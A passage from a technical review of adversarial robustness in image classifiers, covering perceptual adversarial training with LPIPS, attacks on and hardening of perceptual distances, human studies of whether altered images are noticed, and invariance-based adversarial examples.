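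To check the distance against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original photograph and its altered version, one after the other, for a second each. The workers said whether the two were the same or different. The team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

The table shows how often they called altered pairs different, at three budgets for each attack. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format stores, rather than changing pixels directly.

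| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average AlexNet LPIPS for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). Even LPIPS computed from an untrained network correlated better than L2 distance did. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph.

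PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS bounds, but people noticed LPA's changes up to three times as often. LPA may have found images whose distance LPIPS underestimates, or PPGD's images may have fallen short of the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people noticing the changes 27% of the time at the bound they used for evaluation.

### Training inside the perceptual ball

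Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training with Fast-LPA as the attack. The first table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. "All four" is union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks listed before it. PAT uses none of these attacks in training. The "worst of four" network trained on all of them, using whichever attack raised the loss most for each image.

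| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
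| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The second table gives the ImageNet-100 results for the adversarially trained networks, with the medium budgets from the human study. Union accuracy here also includes the JPEG attack. An ordinary network was 89.1% accurate on unaltered images but at most 2.4% under any one attack.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
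|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

On ImageNet-100, PAT more than doubled the union accuracy of L2 training, mainly because it did better against stAdv and ReColorAdv. On unaltered images, the AlexNet version was no less accurate than the L2-trained network, but all these networks were far less accurate than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the PAT version with the best union accuracy was 23 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network.

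Self-bounded PAT barely beat worst-of-four training on CIFAR-10, but it took a quarter of the time and didn't require the developer to know the attacks in advance.

PAT did not make the networks robust inside the LPIPS ball itself. LPA reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

### Does one bound cover many attacks?

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PAT's success to the different attacks having similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate LPIPS ball might include them all. An L2 or L∞ ball would have to be huge to do the same, which the researchers expect would ruin accuracy.

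Part of their evidence is that nearly every image vulnerable to L2 attacks or stAdv was also vulnerable to LPA. But LPA fooled every ImageNet-100 network in the table on at least 97% of images, so its successes will overlap with those of any other attack. The overlap also only shows that the same original photographs were vulnerable, not that the images stAdv produced were inside the LPIPS ball.

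On CIFAR-10, many of the changes made by the test attacks were probably larger than the training bound allowed. The average LPIPS distance across the four test attacks was 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, and the AlexNet version of PAT had trained with a bound of 1. For self-bounded PAT, the average was 0.88 and the training bound was 0.5. The networks were therefore generalising to changes larger than most of those they had trained on. That is useful, but "one bound covers many attacks" suggests that the test changes fell within the bound.

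The size of the training changes explains some of the gain. Reducing the bound in self-bounded training from 0.5 to 0.4 lowered union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%. With AlexNet, reducing the bound from 1 to 0.7 lowered union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7% but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 71.6% to 80.0%. Size also explains why, on CIFAR-10, PAT withstood stAdv attacks better than training on stAdv itself did. Doubling the budget for stAdv training raised accuracy under the normal stAdv attack from 53.9% to 76.1%, well above PAT's 64.5%. However, union accuracy stayed at 0.2%, so larger changes of a single type don't reproduce PAT's broader robustness.

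The five attacks in these tests make fairly small changes to an existing photograph. None of them rotates the picture, shifts its hue by 180 degrees or redraws it with a generative model. Conspicuous patches fall outside the bound, and large rotations probably do too, because LPIPS compares activations at matching positions. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that even cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it gave an average LPIPS of 0.074, slightly more than the 0.067 for an adversarial change with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

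Learned distances can also be large for harmless noise. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) compared several threat models on a photograph of a lionfish. Both L2 distance and DreamSim, a newer learned distance that combines three large vision networks, were high for random noise that left the fish recognisable. A DreamSim ball large enough to include that noise could also include changes that alter the label.

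### Fooling the distance

A learned distance is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can search for images on which it is wrong. *E-LPIPS* (2019) showed that LPIPS can be made too small or too large. One attack kept the LPIPS distance from a source image small while pulling the pixels towards a very different picture. The other made a small L2 change that raised LPIPS as much as possible, though the result still looked much like the source.

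The first kind of error lets visibly different images into the ball, so some apparent adversarial examples may no longer belong to their original class. The second kind leaves out images that people can't tell from the original. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues showed how common such images are by searching for changes that maximized the LPIPS distance from the original within an L∞ budget of 0.05. For nearly every ImageNet-100 image, the distance they reached was above 0.5. Their search didn't target a classifier, so it doesn't show how many of these images a PAT network would misclassify.

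Other perceptual distances share this weakness with LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, for which people had agreed unanimously on which version was closer to the reference. The attacker altered that version until the other one had the smaller measured distance to the reference. Every distance they tested was vulnerable, including older ones that use no neural network. Images made with stAdv to fool LPIPS also fooled other distances, so an attacker doesn't need to know which distance a system uses.

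### More robust distances

*E-LPIPS* averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the two images. In the test that pulled the pixels towards a different picture, the attacker could move them only about a fifth as far as with ordinary LPIPS.

R-LPIPS instead applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues tested it on BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with human judgements of which of two distorted versions is closer to a reference. Under an L∞ attack of 8/255, agreement with people ranged from 51% to 70% for LPIPS and from 54% to 75% for R-LPIPS, depending on the type of distortion. The attack seems weak, since one that reversed most judgements would push agreement well below 50%.

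They also reran PPGD and LPA against PAT networks on CIFAR-10, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS but keeping the bound at 0.5. PPGD reduced accuracy to 3.1–4.3%, and LPA to 0.0–0.2%. They presented this as breaking the defence, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to the same pixel noise, so the same bound probably allows larger changes. A fair comparison would first match the two bounds by how often people notice the changes.

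Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, wanted a perceptual distance with guaranteed robustness. They first attacked DreamSim on NIGHTS, a dataset of similarity judgements about larger images. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time, but only 16.7% of the time after the reference image was changed by an L2 distance of at most 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size shifts each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps.

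LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does in L2 distance. The network also scales its output f(x) to length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. The team proved that changing one image by δ can then change the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. For a choice between two versions x₀ and x₁, no change to the reference smaller than

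R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

can reverse the answer, where M is the gap between the two distances. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.4 and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, R is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The guarantee covers very small changes. One version of LipSim agreed with people 82.9% of the time on unaltered images. The proof covered 66.4% of choices at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 23.5% at 108/255 (0.42).

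Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They adversarially trained CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images, and used the angle between its outputs for two images as the distance between them. The table shows agreement with human judgments before and after attacks on the reference image, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 or an L2 budget of 3.

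| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS | BAPPS, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| The same, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

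R-LPIPS's agreement on BAPPS fell to only 7.0% under this attack, even though the L∞ budget was half that of its original evaluation. The two evaluations attacked different images in each set of three, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the original one overstated R-LPIPS's robustness.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, yet here it raised CLIP's agreement with people. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people.

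The new distances are much less robust on BAPPS than on NIGHTS. NIGHTS covers similarity in pose, perspective and the number of objects, while BAPPS covers blur, noise and other low-level distortions, which are closer to what a tester wants to limit. Even the best CLIP distance in the table reaches only 29.2% on BAPPS, so it remains easy to fool on such distortions.

Croce and colleagues tested the distances on judging similarity and searching for images, not on bounding attacks against a classifier. In one test, a filter labelled each image by finding its nearest match in a labelled collection. With DreamSim, the filter recognised 95.6% of unsafe images, but only 5.4% after an attack of 8/255 designed to make it label them safe. With one adversarially trained version of CLIP, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after.

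### LPIPS as a measurement

Several recent papers use LPIPS to measure the distortion in an attack's images rather than to limit it, and they interpret the result cautiously. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for L∞ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It treats a lower distance as evidence of less measured distortion, not of invisibility. At the smallest budget, the standard deviation was 0.07, so the distance for a single image can be far from the average.

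Average LPIPS can also mislead when two attacks succeed on different images, because an attack that works only on easy images may need only small changes, which lowers its average. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore also compares distances on the images where both versions of an attack succeeded.

*DASH* (2025) combines several Lp attacks and adjusts their weights to fool the classifier with as little perceptual distortion as possible. It reports a success rate 20.63% higher than that of AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack, and an LPIPS distance 0.015 lower. But an attack that optimises a distance can score well by exploiting that distance's errors, so testers should compare such attacks on a distance that neither of them optimised, and have people look at the images.

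## Checking with people that the label holds and the change goes unnoticed

Researchers have to show an attack's images to people, because no automatically computed distance can settle whether the images are valid. Asking people what is in a picture shows whether the model is wrong, and asking whether someone has altered it shows whether anyone would notice the attack.

An image can pass either test and fail the other. A bright green dog keeps its label but looks edited. If an attack redraws a handwritten 4 as a tidy 9, people won't suspect an edit, but the label has changed, so a model that answers "9" is correct.

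| Claim | Question | What people see | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | What is in this picture? | The altered image alone | Labels people give the originals |
| The change goes unnoticed | Has someone altered this picture? | Real and altered images, one at a time | Ratings of the real images |
| The result still resembles its source | How similar are these two? | Both images together | Two copies of the same image |

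*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which alters photographs so that vision-language models can't identify their locations, uses separate five-point scales for naturalness and similarity to the original. Similarity matters to someone who wants to post their own photograph, but an attacker can fool a classifier without it.

### Admitting only unambiguous images

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 in which defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get its code and parameters and may submit any image. One confident error breaks the defence, and the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half the prize money. To prevent a classifier from always abstaining, the rules require it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images and get all of those answers right.

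The attackers' images come with no original label, so at least three judges examine each one:

1. Does the photo contain a bird, or a depiction of one? The judge chooses between "definitely yes", two unsure answers and "definitely no". A "definitely" also means that the judge is confident no other judge would guess the opposite.
2. Does it contain a bicycle, or a depiction of one?
3. Which pixels belong to the largest bird or bicycle? Is it complete, unobstructed and real, not a toy or a painting?

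Under the rules in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), an image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture and pass the checks in step 3. The judges would discard a picture of a bird riding a bicycle, for example.

Unanimity is a much stricter rule than a majority vote. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting an ambiguous image, three judges will all accept it 22% of the time, while a majority of five will accept it 68% of the time. The strict rule suits a contest in which one image can decide a prize, but a success rate based on it would leave out many images that matter in practice, such as a bird half hidden by a branch.

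The contest probably never opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up with two fixed pixel attacks and a fixed grid search over rotations and shifts. They expected some defences to pass without being robust, and published an example defence that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1. On Brown and colleagues' leaderboard, a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against every attack, not counting the images on which it could abstain.

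According to a status note from April 2020, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing the full contest. The note was still on the project's page when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied it in 2024. Brown and colleagues last changed the code in September 2020, according to a listing from December 2025 or later. The contest therefore produced a careful procedure for checking labels, but apparently no results from unrestricted attackers.

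### Scoring meaning and quality together

A 2021 competition used human scoring. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool models they couldn't inspect. In the first two stages, a formula multiplied the attack success rate by two automatic scores. One used the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of a neural network's features across two sets of images. The other used LPIPS, mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures.

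The final stage used 5,000 new photographs and human judges. For each altered image that fooled the model, five annotators compared it with the original and voted on whether the meaning had changed. Five also rated its quality on a five-level scale. The final score was

Σ S_s · S_q / 5

where the sum runs over the images that fooled the model. S_s is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality rating. An image with the same meaning and a quality of 4 therefore adds 0.8, while an image with a new meaning adds nothing, however good it looks. (The published list of levels gives the best quality as 1, but the formula rewards high numbers, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale.) The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000.

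Teams can earn similar total scores in different ways. The fourth and fifth teams scored 1,816 and 1,805, but the fourth fooled the model on 95% of images and the fifth on 78%. The fifth team made up most of the difference through better ratings. A tester should therefore report the success rate, the share of valid labels and the quality separately.

Showing annotators the original may also have made them more likely to agree that the label still held. Someone who has just seen a wolf may accept an altered version as the same wolf, even if they would call it a husky on its own. Asking people to name the object without showing them the original avoids this problem.

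Despite the competition's name, at least three of the top five teams added noise within an L∞ budget, so the final ranking is weak evidence about recolouring or generative attacks. The winners tried budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 on each image and kept the smallest one that fooled a separate set of networks. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes this method in more detail.

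### From apparent to valid success

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, 90 of them fool the model, and people give the original label to 65 of those 90 images. The apparent success rate is 90%, but the valid success rate is 65%, because in the other 25 cases people no longer see the original class and the model may be right. Song and colleagues' measure would give 72% (65 out of 90), because it excludes the ten failed attempts.

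The correction can change which attack looks stronger. If a second attack fools the model only 70 times in 100, but people keep the original label on 68 of those 70 images, its valid success rate is 68%, slightly higher than the first attack's.

Labelling every image may cost too much. If the first attack fools a model on 900 of 1,000 photographs, the tester can show people a random sample of 100 from the 900. If people still give 72 of them the original label, the estimated valid success rate is 0.90 × 0.72, or about 65%, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. That sample is too small to show which of the two attacks is better.

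People also mislabel some unaltered images, as they did in the study by Sharif and colleagues. Testers should therefore have people label the originals too, and leave out any that people can't label reliably.

### Asking whether an image looks altered

Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER, the framework behind the strict definition given at the start, to test whether changes go unnoticed. In an early outline, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), they argued that few papers on unrestricted attacks tested their images on people, and that none had statistically significant results. The stAdv study reported a margin of error, but its workers chose the more realistic of two images, which doesn't directly test whether a change goes unnoticed.

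Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and screened them in two steps:

1. **Colour vision.** Participants had to read five test plates correctly, including one with no digit on it.
2. **Understanding the task.** Participants saw six pairs of images and had to pick out the altered image in at least five. The researchers made these alterations by hand in a photo editor, so that nobody practised on the attack under test.

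Each remaining participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw altered images from only one attack. The images appeared one at a time in random order, so participants couldn't compare an altered image with its original side by side.

Six more images served as attention checks. Three had severe, obvious distortions, and three had a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two or more of the six was excluded. Of 599 people invited across six experiments, 346 provided usable ratings. The published counts for each reason for exclusion are unreliable, because in four of the experiments they add up to more than the number of people excluded.

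### Why a non-significant difference proves nothing

Researchers often test whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain. An attacker who wants to show that altered images look real hopes to find no difference, and a small study makes that result easy to get.

Suppose ten people rate real images 0.5 points higher than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gap of a full point, so the study can't show whether people notice the change.

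An equivalence test assumes that the true difference is larger than a tolerance set by the researcher, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes no difference. SCOOTER used a tolerance of 0.2 points. The researcher must reject the assumption with two one-sided tests, one for differences above +0.2 and one for differences below −0.2. Both tests succeed at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. For example, an observed difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06 passes, because the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15.

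With enough ratings, a difference can be statistically significant and still pass. For example, a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02 is clearly above zero and clearly below 0.2.

Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, as do ratings of the same image. Fazlija and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for both before running the two tests.

They based the tolerance on their first three experiments, using 50 million random groups of 50 participants. A group's average rating of real images could differ from the overall average by up to about 0.19. The tolerance reflects how much ratings vary by chance, not how large a difference would matter to a security guard or a content moderator. Researchers with a particular use in mind should choose a tolerance that fits it before collecting ratings.

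### People noticed all six attacks

The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The attackers started from 2,966 clean ImageNet photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. The table shows how often each attack fooled the network and how people rated the images.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
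| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| HSV shift | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Product of densities | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test, and people clearly noticed all of them. A small study can fail the test for lack of data even when people don't notice a change, but here each experiment collected at least 2,500 ratings of altered images, and the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance.

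The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone. People rated ACA's images slightly lower than those from the HSV shift, but in the ACA experiment they were also less sure about the real photographs. They spent more than 8 seconds on each image in the ACA and product experiments, compared with 6 to 7 seconds in the others. Attacks that are harder to spot seem to make people doubt real photographs too.

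The most successful attack was the easiest to notice, and the least successful was the hardest. The attacks in between didn't all follow this pattern. The HSV shift succeeded less often than ACA but was slightly easier to notice. More complex attacks weren't always subtler. The HSV shift adjusts only two numbers but had a smaller gap than NCF, cAdv and DiffAttack.

ACA and the product attack succeeded far less often here than in their original papers, where each fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 about 90% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues used a more robust network, chose photographs that were easy for it to classify, and drew only one sample per photograph for the product attack.

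### What the ratings leave open

All the images were made to fool a single robust network, which may have made the attacks easier to notice, since fooling a robust network can require larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that NCF's and cAdv's colours were more conspicuous than in the original papers. They also tried the images on four ordinary networks and found almost no relation between how subtle an attack was and how many networks it fooled. But those images had been made for the robust network, so the result doesn't settle whether attacks on an ordinary network would be harder to notice. A direct test would attack an ordinary network and have people rate those images.

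The participants were also looking for edits, since the instructions explained common signs of alteration and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling through photographs without being warned about edits would probably notice less, so the ratings are most relevant when a suspicious person inspects each image.

Nobody asked the participants what the images showed, so the experiments didn't test whether people would still give the images their original labels. The success rates in the table are therefore only apparent, since they may include images that no longer fit those labels. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object in an abstract form.

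The ratings are also too few to judge single images. NCF produced about 2,700 successful images, and its 61 participants gave 3,050 ratings, or about one per image. The participants were fairly young (median age 29), and a large share were South African. The researchers could not control which screens the participants used.

### Automatic scores and language models as judges

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tested cheaper substitutes. The table lists the attacks from hardest to easiest for people to notice. TOPIQ is an automatic quality score that compares each altered image with its original. The last column gives the share of altered images that GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, rated as modified.

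| Attack | Human gap | Images (approx.) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of densities | 1.11 | 240 | 1,865 | 0.36 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.28 | 61% |
| HSV shift | 1.98 | 420 | 1,329 | 0.46 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.39 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 910 | 548 | 0.30 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 2,730 | 147 | 0.35 | 95% |

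Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. It placed NCF, the most visible attack, first and the product attack last. NCF also ranked first when the team combined eight automatic measures into one score.

The number of images may explain part of this, because Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and the two attacks with the fewest images had the highest distances. A set scores better on some of the other measures if it covers more of the real photographs, which favours an attack that succeeds more often. Two other feature distances rank the HSV shift first instead of NCF. A tester could make the comparison fair by using the same number of images for every attack, made from the same originals.

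Of 15 measures that compare an image with its original, TOPIQ agreed most consistently with people's judgments. But its correlation with human ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for cAdv, ACA and the product attack.

GPT-4o did better. It received instructions based on those for people and rated one image at a time on the same scale. It recognised 96% of the real photographs as real and ranked the attacks much as people did. But it gave the product attack's images an average rating of +0.50, whereas people gave them −0.52, and it caught only 29% of them.

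GPT-4o can therefore rule out an obvious attack, at a cost of under $5 for all 2,966 images. It can't show that an attack is imperceptible, because the attacks it misses are the subtle ones. A newer model may do better. A tester can check this on the images and human ratings that Fazlija and colleagues published, provided the model wasn't trained on them.

*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) used several later models as judges, though on a single image. The attack added cloud and haze to a satellite picture to mislead a vision-language system that retrieves related material. The clouds looked artificial to 21 of 30 people, and the models gave the same answer in 19 of 37 votes. The difference is in the same direction as in GPT-4o's result, but with so few votes it could easily be due to chance. To interpret either figure, we would also need to know how often the same judges call real clouds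 artificial.

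## Testing for changes the classifier wrongly ignores

If an attack redraws a 4 as a clear 9 and the classifier still labels it "4", the classifier is wrong. A standard robustness test counts this prediction as correct, because the test uses the original image's label. To find these errors, testers need people to relabel the altered images.

### Two kinds of error

Researchers call the source of true labels the oracle, O. In practice, O(x) is the label that people give to image x. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an oracle to separate two kinds of adversarial example. Suppose a model f classifies an image x correctly, and an attacker changes it to x*:

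- In a **sensitivity-based** adversarial example, O(x*) = O(x) but f(x*) ≠ f(x). The model reacts to a change that doesn't matter.
- In an **invariance-based** adversarial example, O(x*) ≠ O(x) but f(x*) = f(x). The model ignores a change that does matter.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Correct | Sensitivity-based error |
| **True label changes** | Invariance-based error | Correct only if the prediction matches the new label |

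*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions to the second definition. The change must stay within a set limit, and people must still see a valid class in the result. Without the limit, an attacker who starts from a 3 could submit any 8 that the model already mistakes for a 3.

### Keeping the scores and swapping the rest

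An ordinary network discards information as it computes class scores, so nobody can reconstruct the input exactly from its outputs. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, ten of the 784 outputs are the class scores, z_s, and the other 774, z_n, play no part in the decision. On ImageNet, the network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18.

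The attack takes z_s from one image and z_n from another, then runs the network backwards to get a new image:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

Suppose a new image combines the class scores from a photograph of a goldfish with everything else, z_n, from a photograph of a lorry. In the team's examples, the new image looked like the one that supplied z_n, so this one would look like the lorry, but the network would give it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the goldfish. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, and their scores matched approximately.

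The new image is an invariance-based example relative to the goldfish, because the true label has changed and the prediction hasn't, but it is a sensitivity-based example relative to the lorry. When there is no limit on the change, the type of error depends only on which image the tester treats as the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss. Once a few features predict the label well, the loss gives the network little reason to use others, and evidence about the class remains in z_n. They therefore added a second classifier, with parameters θₙ, that tries to read the label from z_n:

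min over θ, max over θₙ of −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y, and q is the probability the second classifier assigns to it. The second classifier is trained to raise q, while the network is trained to lower it by moving evidence about the class out of z_n. Another term pushes the two groups of outputs toward independence.

To test this, the team added a pixel to each training digit at a position that revealed the class, and left it out of the test images. The invertible network's test error was 57% with the usual loss and 35% with the new loss. When background textures revealed the class instead, the errors were 74% and 60%. The paper reports improvements of up to 38 points, but that figure compares the new network with a ResNet. With the same architecture, the improvements were 22 and 14 points.

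A theorem in the paper states that the class scores keep all the information about the label after such a change in the data. It assumes that z_n carries no information about the label after training, that the change adds none to z_n, and that z_s and z_n together reveal no more about the label than they do separately. The remaining errors suggest that at least one of these assumptions failed in practice.

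### Why an oversized ball forces errors

Let x₁ and x₂ be images with different true labels, A and B, no further apart than the budget:

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε

If a model classifies x₁ correctly and is robust on the whole ball around it, it predicts A for every image in the ball. That includes x₂, whose true label is B, so the model misclassifies x₂. A model that classifies both images correctly must change its prediction inside the ball, and a standard test would count that change as a successful attack on x₁.

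The proof doesn't depend on the Lp norm. If a tester allows rotations of up to 180 degrees, a 6 can become a 9, and a model that is robust over the whole range will still label it a 6.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the extreme example of a model that assigns every image the same label. The model is useless, yet it has no sensitivity-based errors because no attack can change its predictions.

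They also describe a nearly perfect classifier that makes both kinds of error. Its task is to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, but it measures the radius from only 490 of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging the ten ignored coordinates, without changing the prediction. The attacker can also change the prediction for a point on the outer sphere by shrinking the 490 measured coordinates and enlarging the other ten to keep the point on that sphere. Testing for only one kind of error would miss the other.

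Reducing the budget doesn't fully solve the problem either. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. A budget above ε*(x) forces errors, while a smaller one can exclude larger, harmless changes, such as the one-pixel shift of the grating. A distance avoids this trade-off only if it places every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class.

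Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had one could classify new images by keeping one labelled image per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest. A simple formula is therefore unlikely to work for photographs. This limits what training or testing on a ball can achieve, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that avoids both errors, since one that always agreed with people would avoid them.

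### Features that are too robust

If oversized balls force errors, it is surprising that models trained on them still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and these features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2}, drawn from normal distributions with mean z/√d and variance k

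The true label is the sign of x₁. Across all possible inputs, k is large, so the other features are almost useless for predicting the label. The theory assumes that dataset builders remove unusual examples, which reduces k to 1 + α for some small α. This makes x₂ a very good predictor in the dataset, though it doesn't affect the true label. A small share δ of the dataset's labels are also wrong.

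The paper proves two results about this dataset:

1. The most accurate classifier agrees with the true label at least 1 − δ of the time. But an L∞ change of a size proportional to 1/√d can make it wrong on every input, because many tiny changes to x₃ and the later features add up.
2. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy above 1 − α/2 for an L∞ budget of 0.99. Within the same budget, an attacker can make it disagree with the true label on every input.

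The second result follows from the sizes of the features. Since x₂ is always 1 or −1, a change of 0.99 can't reverse its sign. But x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5, so a change of 0.6 reverses the true label. With α = 0.1, the classifier would have a robust accuracy of about 95% by the usual measure and 0% by the true labels. (The proof leaves out the wrong labels in the dataset, which can lower the 95% by up to δ.)

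These results show that overly robust classifiers can exist, but they don't show that adversarial training will find them in real data. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a similar feature in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, though it should reveal little about whether a digit is an 8. L∞ changes of 0.4 barely affect the count.

### Changing the class of a digit

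To test real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people saw a different digit. Their algorithm rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images from other classes and found the one closest to the original digit. It then changed the original in one of two ways:

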